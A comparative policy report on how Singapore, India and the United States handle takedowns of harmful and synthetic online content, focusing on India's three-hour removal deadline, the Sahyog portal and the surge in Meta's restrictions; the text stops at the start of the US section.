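People who fake videos of private individuals often do it out of cruelty rather than for money. Renae Cheng, a content creator, spent two years dealing with AI-generated TikTok videos in which a stranger kissed and groped her, according to AsiaOne's *Online Safety Commission offers hope, but victims want process simplified* (2026). The harasser, who lived overseas, also sent her rape and death threats. A 2025 study by Singapore's media regulator found that platforms took about five days or more to act on valid reports of online harm (Asia News Network, *Singapore Parliament passes online harms Bill*, 2025).

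Parliament passed the Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Act on 5 November 2025. It created a Commissioner of Online Safety, whose commission opened on 29 June 2026. The commissioner can issue a direction on "reason to suspect" that online harm has occurred, according to the Ministry of Law's *The Online Safety Commission Begins Operations on 29 June 2026* (2026). The direction can go to the person who posted the material, the administrator of a page or the platform, and ignoring it is a crime. Besides removal, the Bill published in the Singapore Government Gazette provides for labels, replies by the victim and orders to reduce how many people see the material. A label might be enough for a fake video that is misleading but not intimate or threatening, and the video would stay up.

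The Act covers 13 kinds of harm, but the commission began with five: harassment, stalking, doxxing (publishing someone's identifying details to harm them), intimate image abuse and image-based child abuse. Impersonation and the abuse of faked material are among the eight that the government plans to add in stages. The commission already handles synthetic content that falls under one of the first five, and the commissioner, Francis Ng, has discussed cases of sextortion with AI (Zachariah (2026), in *500+ reports in 2 months*). Victims of harassment or stalking must first report to the platform and allow it 24 hours, while victims of the other three initial harms can go straight to the commission.

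The commission received more than 500 reports in its first two months, mostly about doxxing and harassment. Sardar (2026) reported in *Online Safety Commission received over 500 reports in first two months* that platforms had resolved more than 90% of the reports referred to them. That is a good result for victims, but the figure does not show how many cases involved a formal direction that the poster could challenge.

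Singapore does have a law aimed only at synthetic content, but it applies only during elections. In October 2024 Parliament banned digitally made or altered online election advertising that realistically shows a candidate saying or doing something they did not say or do. The ban runs from the day the president issues the writ of election until the polls close, and it covers flattering fakes as well as damaging ones. The returning officer, who runs the election, can order removal. A social media company that refuses faces a fine of up to S$1 million, and anyone else faces a fine of up to S$1,000, up to a year in prison, or both. Candidates who ask for a removal must declare that the content is fake, and a candidate who lies in the declaration can be fined or lose the seat. The ban first applied in the general election of May 2025.

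### The government as judge of its own orders

The implementation directive is the strongest case of the government acting as judge in its own case. The police belong to the Ministry of Home Affairs, and a platform that objects must appeal to the minister for home affairs, whose decision is final. The minister may consult an advisory committee but doesn't have to follow its advice. If Meta had appealed against its first directive, the minister would have had to decide whether to weaken protection for members of the government.

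The 2026 Bill lets the police impose a penalty of up to S$10 million for each failure to comply with a directive or code, without going to court, and the appeal again goes to the minister. Opening the debate, Goh (2026), in *Second Reading of the Scams (Countermeasures) and Other Matters Bill*, argued that prosecution is an inefficient way to handle less serious breaches and noted that the police must first give the company notice and at least seven days to respond in writing. The company is heard, but not by an independent judge. The government has a stronger due-process case for directions against particular posts and websites, because the tribunal is a judge or magistrate, though one with narrow grounds for intervening.

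The same Bill lets the police order a company to disable a bank, phone or online account for up to 30 days, with one extension, if they suspect the account is linked to scams. Appeals go to the Commissioner of Police, who can pass them to a superintendent. When Elysa Chen, an MP, suggested an appeal channel outside the police, Goh replied that the government would assess appeals fairly and quickly but expected scammers to coach account holders on how to win them. Coaching is a reason to examine appeals carefully, but it doesn't explain why the police should examine them.

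The commission has attracted similar criticism. *Speech by Andre Low On Evidence, fairness, and judicial oversight* (Low, 2025) set out the opposition Workers' Party's objections during the debate on the Act. Low wanted the commissioner to have "reasonable grounds to believe" that harm had occurred, and warned that a citizen's fair criticism of an official might count as harassment because it caused distress. He also objected that a panel appointed by a minister would make the final decision, and proposed an appeal to the High Court on limited grounds. The law that came into operation kept both the lower threshold and the panel. A dissatisfied party has 14 days to ask the commissioner to reconsider and another 14 to appeal to the panel for a fee of S$200. The panel is independent of the commission, as the Ministry of Law says, but Low's concern was its dependence on the minister.

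The government's main argument for the commission was speed. Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information, told Parliament that victims want harmful material taken down quickly. A lower threshold helps with that when the material is an intimate image that hardly anyone could have a lawful reason to post, but it is harder to defend for criticism of an official. Low was also concerned that the Bill did not require the commissioner to publish reasons. Neither that requirement nor an appeal to the High Court after removal would have delayed any removal.

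## India: the law behind the three-hour order

An Indian official who sends a platform a takedown notice must give written reasons, whereas Singapore's police do not have to give any for a direction. Indian officials send their reasons only to the platform. Since 20 February 2026, platforms have had three hours to comply with a notice, whether the content is synthetic or ordinary.

The courts have not finally settled whether Parliament gave officials this power. The dispute concerns two provisions of the Information Technology Act 2000. Section 69A expressly allows the government to block content and sets out a procedure for doing so. Section 79 is a safe harbour, and the government treats one of its exceptions as a second way to get content removed.

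### Section 69A: a committee and a hearing

Section 69A lets the central government order a platform to block content on a closed list of grounds: the sovereignty and integrity of India, defence, the security of the state, friendly relations with other countries, public order, and incitement to serious offences connected with any of these. Fraud, defamation and obscenity are not on the list. Platform staff who disobey face up to seven years in prison.

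Rules from 2009 set out the procedure. A ministry or state government sends its request to a designated officer, who must be at least a joint secretary, a senior civil service rank. A committee of officials from several ministries and the national cyber-emergency team examines it. The designated officer must make reasonable efforts to identify the person who posted the content or the platform that hosts it, and allow at least 48 hours for a reply. The committee makes a recommendation, and the top civil servant in the IT ministry decides. In an emergency, that official can block the content first, and the committee considers the case within 48 hours.

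This is more procedure than Taiwan or Singapore offers the person who posted the content, but it has gaps. Every member of the committee is a government official. The rules require confidentiality, and their wording lets officials hear the platform instead of the user. According to Scroll, X (then Twitter) went to court in 2022 over Section 69A orders that blocked whole accounts instead of particular posts, and lost the following year.

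### Section 79(3)(b): what a platform risks by ignoring a notice

A platform keeps the Section 79 safe harbour only if it acts as a neutral carrier and exercises due diligence. Under clause (3)(b), it loses that protection if it learns, or the government notifies it, that someone is using material on its service to commit an unlawful act, and it does not promptly remove the material. The clause does not mention a committee or a hearing, and it has no list of grounds, so it can reach fraud and fake intimate images, which Section 69A does not obviously cover.

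In theory, a platform that disagrees with a notice can leave the post up, but it then loses its safe harbour, the usual defence if someone sues or prosecutes it over the post. Rule 7 of the government's 2021 rules for platforms withdraws the safe harbour from any platform that breaks those rules, which can be read as removing the protection for all posts, not just the disputed one.

According to a headline on ThePrint's *Sahyog portal* page, a parliamentary panel found that no platform had ever lost its safe harbour, even though some had complied late. A company's lawyers would still be reluctant to let it be the first, especially to keep a user's joke online.

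### The Sahyog portal

The Ministry of Home Affairs launched the Sahyog ("cooperation") portal in October 2024. Its cybercrime centre built the portal, according to Hindustan Times' *The government's two routes to getting social media posts taken down, explained* (2026). The government says that Sahyog automates the sending of notices under the Act and brings authorised agencies and platforms together, as The Week's *Delhi HC asks Centre to respond* (2025) reported. Central ministries, state governments and police officers can use it.

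Suppose a police force wants to remove the advertisement in which a cloned finance minister sells a trading app, and its list of links also includes the comedian's clip about a tax on naps. An authorised officer approves a notice that names the law, the unlawful act and the two links. The portal delivers the notice to the platform, and the three hours begin on receipt. The comedian has no part in this process. The Wire examined the portal's user manual and found that it did not describe any independent review before an official orders a removal.

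The portal delivers notices that would have the same legal force if sent by email. It matters because it makes sending a notice easy for thousands of offices that would rarely have taken a case to the Section 69A committee.

### The October 2025 safeguards

Until late 2025, the rules did not say how senior an official had to be to notify a platform, or what the notice had to contain. The law firm Nishith Desai Associates linked the change to platforms' complaints about vague notices from officials whose authority was unclear.

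The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) rewrote the clause through the *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2025*, which took effect on 15 November 2025. The clause now requires removal only after a court order or a "reasoned intimation, in writing". The officer who signs the intimation must be at least a joint secretary, or a director where an office has no joint secretary. A police signatory must be at least a deputy inspector general with special authorisation. The intimation must give the legal basis, the nature of the unlawful act and the exact web address or other location of the content.

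These requirements should stop a junior officer from making a general demand that a platform remove content on a topic. Requiring a senior rank is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because a senior official may know no more about satire or securities law than a junior one. In May 2026, for example, the Ministry of Information and Broadcasting (2026) named its joint secretary for films as an officer who can send such notices.

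The amendment also requires a monthly review, in which a secretary, the highest-ranking civil servant in a department, must check that every notice was necessary, proportionate and consistent with the law. MeitY's *Government notifies amendments to Rule 3(1)(d) of the IT Rules, 2021* (2025) presented the review as part of a balance between citizens' rights and the state's regulatory powers.

But the rule does not say what should happen when a notice fails the review. The secretary does not have to withdraw it, the platform does not have to restore the post, and nobody has to tell the post's author. The volume of removals also makes careful review doubtful. *Blocked, never told why*, by Surya and Usmani, reports that Meta restricted 5.44 million pieces of content of all kinds in India in the first half of 2026.

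### From 36 hours to three

Three months later the ministry cut four time limits. It published the change in the gazette on 10 February and brought it into force ten days later (MeitY, 2026).

| What the platform receives | Old limit | Limit since 20 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A court order or a written government notice | 36 hours | 3 hours |
| A complaint about nudity, sexual acts or impersonation from the person affected, or someone acting for them | 24 hours | 2 hours |
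| Most other user requests to remove prohibited content | 72 hours | 36 hours |
| Other user complaints | 15 days | 7 days |

The three-hour limit has no exception for nights, weekends or small companies. A company that receives a notice at 1 a.m. must comply by 4 a.m. That is enough time to find and hide a post, but rarely enough to ask a lawyer whether the notice is right, let alone to ask the user.

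The public never had the chance to comment on the three-hour limit, because the consultation draft had kept the 36-hour limit, as ThePrint reported. The ministry had consulted mainly on labels for synthetic content.

The two-hour limit is a notice-and-removal duty because a private person starts the process. SCC Online's *MeitY Advisory to Social Media Platforms on Unlawful Online Content* set out the earlier 24-hour version, under which the affected person or a representative could complain. Someone who finds a fake nude image of herself on a platform therefore doesn't need to persuade the police first. A delay of even a few hours matters a great deal because others can save and repost the image.

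The same clause covers impersonation, where lawful uses are much more common, and the rule does not mention parody. The finance minister could personally complain that the nap-tax clip is an impersonation, and the platform would have two hours to take reasonable steps to remove it, an hour less than after a Supreme Court order.

The amendment also favours removal in two other ways. The central or state government can now authorise several police officers of the required rank to send notices, whereas the October text appeared to provide for only one. It also states that a platform does not lose its safe harbour by removing content in compliance with the rules, including with automated tools. A platform may therefore lose its protection by leaving up an unlawful post, but not by removing a lawful one after a notice.

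Large platforms must also deploy tools to find exact copies of content they removed after an official notice. Previously they only had to "endeavour" to do so. A mistaken notice about the comedian's clip could therefore affect other people who posted the same file.

### What counts as synthetic

The February amendment defined "synthetically generated information" as audio or visual material made or altered with a computer so that it appears real and shows a person or event in a way that viewers are likely to take for the real thing. The definition excludes AI-written text, so a chatbot-written scam message does not need a label, although officials can still order its removal as ordinary unlawful content.

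The definition excludes routine editing (such as colour correction and compression), good-faith documents and teaching materials, and changes that only improve accessibility or translation. Without these exceptions, almost every photograph taken on a modern phone might need a label.

The rules require services that let people make or share synthetic material to use technical measures that stop users from producing unlawful kinds, such as child abuse material, non-consensual intimate images, false documents, and depictions of a person's voice or conduct that are likely to deceive. Other synthetic material must carry a prominent label and, where technically feasible, permanent metadata that identifies the tool that made it.

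The law firm Hogan Lovells explains in *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content* that platforms with more than five million registered users in India must also ask users whether an upload is synthetic, check the answer with technical tools and label the upload if it is.

If the comedian labels the nap-tax clip, it should be lawful, since viewers who know the voice is cloned are unlikely to be deceived. But an official who disagrees can still order it removed, and the three-hour limit applies whether or not the clip is labeled.

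### Shreya Singhal and the case X lost

Both sides in the litigation rely on *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India* (2015). The Supreme Court struck down the Act's offence of sending offensive messages but upheld Section 69A, largely because of its narrow grounds and its safeguards. It also kept Section 79(3)(b), but narrowed it so that platforms would not have to judge millions of user complaints themselves. A platform has to act on a court order or government notification, which must stay within the subjects on which Article 19(2) of the constitution allows limits on speech. Those subjects include public order, decency, defamation and incitement to an offence.

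The judgment is awkwardly worded on the crucial question of whether a government notification is enough without a court order. One sentence refers only to a court order, and the next refers to a court order "and/or" a notification by the government. The 2025 rule text also seems to go beyond what the court allowed, because it lists most of the Article 19(2) subjects and then adds any information prohibited under any law. The government may well need that last category to order the removal of a fraudulent advertisement, because fraud is not a listed subject. Indian courts have, however, long accepted that the government can regulate deceptive advertising.

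X challenged the notices and the portal in the Karnataka High Court on 5 March 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Supreme Court stayed high court proceedings challenging validity of content takedown orders*. DigiPub, an association of digital news outlets, argued on X's side. Justice M. Nagaprasanna dismissed the case on 24 September 2025. He held that *Shreya Singhal* concerned an earlier set of rules and could not simply be applied to the 2021 rules. He also held that X, as a foreign company, could not invoke the right to free speech that the constitution gives to citizens.

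The second finding limits the reach of X's defeat, because an Indian user can invoke that right. The Wire reported that Kunal Kamra, a comedian who has long mocked the government, and Haresh Jagtiani, a senior lawyer, filed their own petitions in the Bombay High Court in February 2026. According to Gupta's *X Corp vs Sahyog Portal*, X had by then appealed in Karnataka, arguing that agencies were illegally using Section 79(3)(b) and the rule made under it.

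### Is a notice an order?

The government can point out that section 79(3)(b) of the Act expressly mentions notification by the government or its agency, and that *Shreya Singhal* did not remove those words. On this view, immunity from liability is a privilege to which Parliament can attach conditions, and a notice does not block anything, because a platform that is confident in a post can keep it up and defend it in court, as a newspaper would.

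The government also has a strong practical argument. If Section 69A were the only route, officials would have no quick way to deal with a fake investment advertisement or a fake nude image, because neither clearly falls within the section's grounds. They would have to go to court, which took the National Stock Exchange nearly fifteen weeks.

X argues that Section 79 only describes when a platform has a defence and does not empower officers to issue blocking orders. Bar & Bench's *Supreme Court stays High Court cases involving challenge to Centre's Sahyog portal* summarised X's position that such orders can come only under Section 69A, with the safeguards of the 2009 rules. If officials could get the same result by sending a notice, they would have little reason to go through the committee, and any department could avoid the safeguards that led the Supreme Court to uphold Section 69A.

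The government's reading of the wording is stronger, but X describes more accurately how the system now works. A platform that must decide within three hours, with its safe harbour at stake, has little real choice. If the notice is not an order, as the government argues, the decision to remove the comedian's clip belongs to the platform, even though the platform acted only because of the notice.

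The comedian can complain to the platform, which has seven days to respond, and then appeal the platform's decision to a committee that the central government appoints. To challenge the official's notice itself, the comedian has to find out that it exists and then petition a High Court.

X's reading would still allow quick removal. Parliament could add fraud and intimate images to Section 69A and shorten the procedure for them. That would take a new law, with a public debate about which kinds of content justify faster removal.

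### Four cases on hold

On 22 July 2026 the Supreme Court stayed four pending cases: the appeals by X and DigiPub in Karnataka, and the petitions by Kamra and Jagtiani in Bombay. Its brief order in *Union of India & Anr. versus Digipub News India Foundation & Ors* (2026) left the rules in force, so officials could keep sending notices. The court set the next hearing for 10 August.

The Supreme Court granted the stay on the central government's request to move all four cases there. The Tech Trace's *SC stays challenges to Section 79(3)(b) content takedown regime*, which reviewed the petition, reported the government's argument that two High Courts had read *Shreya Singhal* in opposite ways. Karnataka had upheld the takedown rule, while Bombay had struck down a rule against posts about the central government that an official fact-checking unit identified as false. The newsletter objected that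 the two rules address different questions, since the fact-checking rule concerns what users may not post and the takedown rule concerns how platforms must remove unlawful content.

The government reasonably argues that platforms need one answer for the whole country, but the delay favours the government. The rules remain in force, the only full ruling on the takedown rule was in its favour, and the citizens' petitions, which could test the free speech argument that X could not make, are on hold.

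Both Bombay petitions were still stalled in September. Benwal (2026), in *Bombay High Court Adjourns Sine Die Petition Filed By Kunal Kamra*, reported that the court had adjourned them on 11 September without setting a new date. Other litigation about the portal has continued. In August the Gujarat High Court was hearing a dispute over a direction for X to join Sahyog, according to LiveLaw.

In October the Supreme Court expressed hope that the portal could help combat child abuse material. Hindustan Times' *Sahyog Portal could detect, remove child abuse material* (2026) quoted the court as saying that its expectations went well beyond what the portal could currently do. The remark suggests that the court may be reluctant to shut the portal down, though it is not a ruling on whether the portal is lawful, and child abuse material is the easiest use of the portal to justify.

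### The March 2026 draft

In March 2026, while the litigation was under way, MeitY proposed further amendments. One would require platforms to comply with the ministry's clarifications, advisories, guidelines and codes of practice. According to a note on Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' articles, a platform could lose its immunity for ignoring an advisory. An informal request from the ministry could then threaten a platform's immunity much as a formal notice does, without the signature, legal basis or web address that the October 2025 amendment requires.

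A second proposal would extend the government's oversight of online news to ordinary users who post about current affairs. Under these rules, a committee of officials hears complaints about news content, and the government can block that content in an emergency. A journalist with a YouTube channel or a citizen who films a protest could come under a system the ministry designed for publishers.

The draft was still pending on 22 August 2026. Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026) reported that the ministry might bring the rule on advisories into force before the rest.

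Hindustan Times' *Tell users about takedown notices* (2026), published on 2 December, reported that MeitY had asked platforms, in its latest advisory, to share government takedown notices with the people affected and to explain the action taken and the alleged violation. Large platforms already have to notify users when they remove a post on their own initiative, but the rules don't require this when an official has asked for the removal. With a copy of the notice, the comedian would at least know which office to challenge and on what legal ground.

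The advisory does not cover Section 69A orders, so users could end up learning more about removals under Section 79 than about those under Section 69A, which provides for a committee and a hearing. Because it is only an advisory, a platform that does not disclose a notice to users probably faces no penalty unless the ministry puts the duty into the rules or adopts the draft clause on advisories.

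## India: what happened after the deadline was cut

Meta publishes the fullest record of what followed the February 2026 amendment. Every six months it reports how many items it has hidden in each country to comply with local law. In India it hid about 28,000 in the first half of 2025, according to Surya and Usmani, and 41,400 in the second half. In the first half of 2026 it hid 5.44 million, although the three-hour limit applied for only a little over four of those months. X publishes no comparable figures, according to Newslaundry's *Takedown orders surge on Meta amid crackdown on posts mocking Modi* (2026), so outsiders can't tell whether it had a similar jump.

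### What Meta counts

The count covers items that Meta hides because they break a local law but not the company's own rules. Meta reports what it deletes under its own rules separately. An item can be a single comment or an account with thousands of followers. The 41,400 items in late 2025 included 23,000 Facebook posts, 935 comments and 3,540 Instagram accounts, according to The News Minute's *‘Bid to eliminate the messenger’*.

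A few countries legally require Meta to restrict content automatically and at scale, which makes their totals much higher. The Hindu reported in April 2026 that India had joined this group, according to The Wire's *India now among countries where Facebook, Instagram can automatically restrict content*. Meta said most of the 5.44 million restrictions reflected automated compliance requirements and not a matching rise in individual orders, according to Fathima Zahra H's *Meta’s content restrictions in India surge 131-Fold to 54.4 Lakh*. The restricted material included online gaming, AI-generated depictions of public figures, gender-based harassment and content promoting communal hostility.

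Indonesia, which Meta also treats this way, had 20.6 million restrictions in the same six months. The two countries made up 96% of Meta's worldwide total of 27.1 million, and South Korea came third with about 410,000. Automated totals can also swing sharply. The worldwide count fell from 84.6 million in the second half of 2024 to 35 million in the first half of 2025, which Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* attributes to fewer automated blocks in Indonesia. Unlawful posting there is unlikely to have fallen that much in six months, so a jump in an automated total is weak evidence that people were posting more unlawful material.

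### Notices and web addresses

In August 2026, the Press Information Bureau (PIB), the government's press office, announced that authorities had flagged about 298,000 social media web addresses for removal between March and July. State governments sent 244,000 of them, or 82%, according to Business Today's *India seeks takedown of nearly 3 lakh social media posts* (2026). The Home Ministry's cybercrime centre, I4C, sent 51,000 in connection with cyber, infrastructure and stock-investment scams, according to Alt News' *Meta bans posts by Indian Youth Congress, Aam Aadmi Party* (2026). That would account for nearly all the rest.

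PIB was responding to the Indian Express, which had obtained data on nearly 195,000 blocking orders over the same five months. Almost 100,000 went to Instagram, around 80,000 to Facebook and nearly 15,000 to YouTube. The News Minute's *1 takedown order every 68 seconds* compared that total with the 2,312 orders officials sent through the Sahyog portal in the year to October 2025.

| Unit | Period | Platforms | Total |
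|---|---|---|---|
| Items Meta hid in India | January to June 2026 | Facebook and Instagram | 5.44 million |
| Web addresses officials flagged | March to July 2026 | Social media platforms | 298,000 |
| Blocking orders | March to July 2026 | Instagram, Facebook and YouTube | 195,000 |
| Orders through Sahyog | October 2024 to October 2025 | 19 platforms | 2,312 |
| Items blocked under Section 79(3)(b) | Up to March 2025 | Not stated | 111,185 |

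The two counts for March to July are compatible if a typical order listed one or two addresses. An order can cover hundreds of posts, but orders that large must be rare if the average is about 1.5 addresses.

The 2025 figures are harder to reconcile. Officials had blocked 111,185 items by March 2025, so 2,312 orders can cover them only if each order listed very many items or if most requests were sent outside the portal. The roughly 200-fold rise in daily orders therefore probably overstates the increase in how much content officials wanted removed. Some of the rise may come from shorter notices and from more offices using Sahyog instead of email.

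Both official counts are far below Meta's. Even if all 298,000 addresses had been on Facebook or Instagram, and officials had flagged them all by the end of June, they would account for about one in 18 of the hidden items. Meta's software must have found most of the rest.

Some of these were probably the exact copies that large platforms have had to look for since February, so one notice about a popular meme could hide thousands of posts. *Meta Streamlines State Censorship in India with Automated Takedowns* (Iyer, 2026) argues that Meta now goes further and restricts content without any explicit order.

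There is some evidence of keyword filtering. In July, Instagram twice removed an Alt News post about a Bollywood film. A third version stayed up after the outlet deleted two references to Burhan Wani, a Kashmiri militant, according to SFLC.in's *Censorship by Uncertainty*. The filter may enforce Meta's own rules, because searches for the name also led to a message about community guidelines. But in August the government warned Meta that keyword-based takedowns can remove legitimate posts and asked for human review, according to Business Standard's *Need a human touch* (2026). Companies have three hours to act on each notice, which leaves little time for human review.

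### The link between Sahyog and Meta

The News Minute, citing the Indian Express, reported that Meta has connected its systems directly to Sahyog, so a post that an official flags on the portal can be removed from Facebook or Instagram without any Meta employee looking at it.

The government called the Indian Express article misleading and disputed its claims that Meta had automated blocking to meet the three-hour limit and that blocks had surged during the Delhi protests, according to News On AIR's *Govt debunks article claiming content blocks surged during Delhi protests* (2026). PIB said the link dated from 2025 and that Meta had asked for it. It also came close to defending the lack of staff review. It calculated that Indian users post 78,703 items every 68 seconds, so moderators can hardly check everything, and one of those items can reasonably be expected to be unlawful. That may well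 be true, but it doesn't show that officials identified the unlawful item correctly.

The link undermines the October 2025 requirement that officials give written reasons, since nobody at Meta has to read them if software carries out the notice. It also weakens the government's argument in court that a notice is not an order because the platform can refuse it.

Meta could have handled police notices differently. The Wire reports that X does not comply when it thinks the content is lawful. Meta restricts content first, and even if it later agrees that a removal was unlawful, it waits for the government to issue an unblocking order. A Meta employee told Newslaundry that the company had to comply or lose its safe harbour. That risk is real, and larger for a company with about 600 million users in India. But by restricting first, Meta has given up the chance to catch mistakes that a brief review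 might reveal.

Some notices looked defective enough to fail such a check. On 1 April the cybercrime department of Goa's police filed a one-page complaint about an Instagram account with more than 150,000 followers, alleging defamatory content about the state's chief minister and other prominent people. The complaint cited no individual post, and Meta blocked the whole account in India. X received two notices about posts by Sachin Gupta, a freelance journalist. Gupta said police inspectors in two districts had sent them, although the rules require a deputy inspector general, several ranks higher. A senior officer may have approved the notices, but senior officers in both districts told Gupta they knew nothing about them.

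### What users were told

Instagram restricted a video about coverage of the student protests within minutes of Maktoob Media, an independent news outlet, uploading it on 21 July. Instagram attributed the restriction to "an automated system" that Meta had set up to comply with the IT rules. Software probably made the decision, since an officer would hardly have had time to find the video, write down reasons and get a senior signature.

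Alt News' *Government orders trigger sweeping Instagram censorship days after CJP protest* found that users who clicked "See why" got much the same sentence again. The messages did not name the authority that requested the removal or the words that broke the law. In most countries Meta tells users which authority made a request. India is one of seven exceptions, primarily because of "legal obligations and regulatory considerations".

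X gave at least one user more information. Surya and Usmani reported that X notified the film critic Prashanth Rangaswamy that it had restricted a satirical post at the request of the IT ministry, MeitY. The post was about a party's position on a bill to redraw parliamentary constituencies. This casts some doubt on Meta's claim that the law prevents such disclosure, though X may be willing to take a risk that Meta avoids.

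Users have a formal right to complain to the platform and then appeal, as MeitY reminded them in a circular on 6 August. But in several cases that Alt News examined, users saw no option to appeal and got no reply to their emails.

The case of Shrishti Khanna, who makes political videos, shows how the two kinds of removal differ. In June Instagram suspended Khanna's account, citing copyright. Khanna appealed, and Meta admitted a mistake and restored the account. On 7 July the account, which had 104,000 followers, became unavailable in India under Section 79(3)(b). This time Khanna received no notification and found out from followers and Meta's settings pages. Khanna's remaining option was to petition the Delhi High Court.

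Prime Minister Narendra Modi got a much faster remedy when Facebook blocked a video he had posted on 23 July, addressed to the protesting students. The block lasted a few hours, and Meta called it a technical glitch. A parliamentary committee threatened the company's safe harbour and gave its chief executive three days to apologise. Meta's head of global affairs flew to India to apologise.

### From fakes of politicians to criticism of them

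Before the amendment, much of the content that Meta restricted in India was synthetic. Meta's *India* page reports that in the second half of 2025 the company restricted more than 22,000 items after police submitted court orders about AI-generated content on local politicians. It restricted about 9,000 more after directions from two ministries and I4C, on subjects that included manipulated media, fraud, defamation and hate speech.

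Delhi Police sent Meta notices about two AI-generated videos by the opposition Congress party that showed Modi with the billionaire Gautam Adani. Meta decided that the videos broke none of its own rules but restricted them anyway to protect its safe harbour, according to Digital Watch's *Meta restricts Congress AI videos in India*.

In 2026 officials and Meta's systems also restricted ordinary journalism. The digital rights group SFLC.in (Software Freedom Law Center) gathered about 40 such cases up to August. One was a reel with 2.6 million views about the effect of a planned Google data centre on Dalit land. *India*, a statement from the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders (RSF), attributed the reel's removal to government orders. In March several Kashmiri news outlets lost access to their accounts in India during protests over the death of Iran's leader, Ali Khamenei, and reportedly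 received no official explanation.

An unnamed official told the German broadcaster DW that the removals were meant to stop misleading content from inflaming a sensitive geopolitical situation and did not target legitimate criticism. That could explain some of the March cases, but not the data-centre reel.

Governments of different parties have used the power. Police in Telangana, which Congress governs, asked X to remove 41 posts about violence against a schoolteacher, including some by journalists and a fact-checker. In August, Meta removed dozens of news posts critical of Kerala's state government. The chief minister and home minister denied asking for this, but Meta told one of the news channels that it had acted on a legal request from the government. Meta later restored the posts, and the public still doesn't know who sent the request.

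### The protests of July and October

In May 2026 India's chief justice called unemployed young people cockroaches. A satirical Instagram page took the name Cockroach Janta Party (CJP), gained about 25 million followers and led protests over leaked exam papers. The protests began in Delhi on 6 June and ended on 25 July, when the education minister resigned.

On 22 July the CJP's Instagram account was briefly unavailable in India, with a message citing a legal request. One of its spokespeople, Ashutosh Ranka, lost four videos, including one that showed police stopping food from reaching the protest site. Police said their social media team had flagged 450 posts with deepfake or AI-generated material, according to Newslaundry's *As cops target ‘offensive’ posts, Jantar Mantar reportage and reels are disappearing* (2026). The report also described restrictions on posts that contained nothing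 crude or abusive.

The CJP protested again on 10 October, this time over the removal of voters from the electoral rolls. That day MeitY sent Meta an advisory asking it to check that its recommendation algorithms did not expose users disproportionately to a limited set of narratives. Iyer reported that the next day Instagram restricted a reel, viewed more than 11 million times, that showed police trying to detain a woman clinging to a pole. MeitY did not ask for the reel's removal in the advisory, and the timing alone does not show that the advisory led to the restriction.

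By mid-October, SFLC.in's Free Speech Tracker had documented more than 200 posts taken down in connection with the protests. The tracker records reported restrictions case by case, according to Inforrm's *Global Freedom of Expression Columbia University newsletter 13 August 2026* (2026). It is also meant to support the people affected. SFLC.in's *Silencing Digital Dissent* (2026) reproduces the posts so that readers can judge whether they look unlawful.

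This method can show that a particular removal happened, but it is poor at measuring proportions. Someone whose protest video is removed has a reason to contact SFLC.in, while a scammer whose fake trading advertisement is removed does not. SFLC.in found that most of the content taken down after the student protests was political, but it had set out to track political and protest-related speech, so the finding is weak evidence of what share of all removals in India was political.

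### The government's reply

The government says that, over the past two years, most of the unlawful content flagged by I4C has involved transnational financial fraud, child sexual abuse material and offences against women and children. This may well be accurate, but I4C sent only about 17% of the addresses from March to July. The government's reply does not cover the 82% that came from the states, whose police sent the notices about Gupta's posts and the Goa account.

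It also fits poorly with Meta's total. Fraud and child abuse material break Meta's own rules, so Meta should mostly delete them everywhere and leave them out of its local-law count. Meta acted on 5.3 million pieces of child sexual exploitation content in India in the first half of 2026, according to The New Indian Express' *5.3 million child exploitation content pieces acted on in India* (2026). That number is close to 5.44 million only by coincidence, though the two counts could overlap if Meta's software hides a flagged post before anyone checks it against the company's rules.

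The government also pointed to the periodic reviews of notices. These would be more reassuring if it published how many notices failed review and how many posts were restored as a result.

### How much of it was synthetic?

Just over half of Meta's Indian restrictions in late 2025 involved AI-generated content about local politicians, based on the 22,000 items from court orders. No equivalent share is available for 2026. Meta's list of affected material for the first half of the year includes AI depictions of public figures, online gaming and threats to national sovereignty, but gives no numbers for them. The government's figure of 298,000 addresses also does not separate synthetic from ordinary content.

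The 2025 share of synthetic items can't be used to estimate the 2026 number, because that share came mainly from court orders and the 2026 total came mainly from software. Applying it would give nearly three million synthetic items, but that would be an unsupported guess. The totals also don't show how many of the hidden posts were lawful or how many Meta later restored.

### Did the three-hour limit cause the rise?

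The timing of the rise fits the shorter deadline, and the mechanism is obvious, since a company that has to act within three hours, day and night, has a strong reason to let software do the work. The earlier trend can't account for the rise. Meta's Indian count roughly tripled from the first half of 2023 to the first half of 2025, then grew by about half over the next six months. Another increase of that size would have brought it to around 62,000.

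The protests can't explain it either. They began on 6 June, so they overlapped with less than four weeks of Meta's half-year, and the July removals fall outside that period. The Hindu had already reported in April that Meta was complying with orders on a large scale. A senior official told the Indian Express that a significant share of the blocking orders came while the protests were gathering momentum. PIB disputes this, but neither side published monthly figures.

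An increase in notices explains part of the rise. The deadline applies to platforms and gives the police no direct reason to send more notices, though quick results may make sending them seem more worthwhile. The February amendment also let governments authorise several police officers to send notices, and state elections and tensions over Iran gave them more to object to. But even 298,000 addresses are far fewer than 5.44 million items.

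The duty to find exact copies is a better explanation for the size of the total. It took effect on the same day as the shorter deadline, it fits Meta's statement about automated compliance, and it could have produced millions of restrictions even under the old 36-hour limit. The link to Sahyog is a weaker explanation if the government is right that it dates from 2025, because Meta restricted only 41,400 items in the second half of that year. But Meta may have kept some staff review at first and dropped it when the deadline was shortened.

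The amendment as a whole therefore very probably caused most of the rise, but the figures can't separate the effect of the three-hour limit from that of the copy-matching duty. The deadline's effect is probably clearer in the lack of staff review than in the total. Monthly figures from YouTube and X, which had to meet the same deadline, would help show how much of the rise came from the law and how much from the system Meta built to comply with it.

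## United States: 48 hours to remove intimate deepfakes

Section 3 of the U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) gives a platform 48 hours to remove an intimate image, real or synthetic, once the person it shows reports that someone published it without their consent. Because this is a notice-and-removal duty, the FTC does not decide which images should be removed. No U.S. federal official can send a platform a list of links and a three-hour deadline, as Indian officials can.

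President Trump signed the Act on 19 May 2025. Section 2 immediately made publishing such images a federal crime, punishable by up to two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child. Platforms had a year to prepare for Section 3, which the FTC has enforced since 19 May 2026.

### Who can ask, and for what

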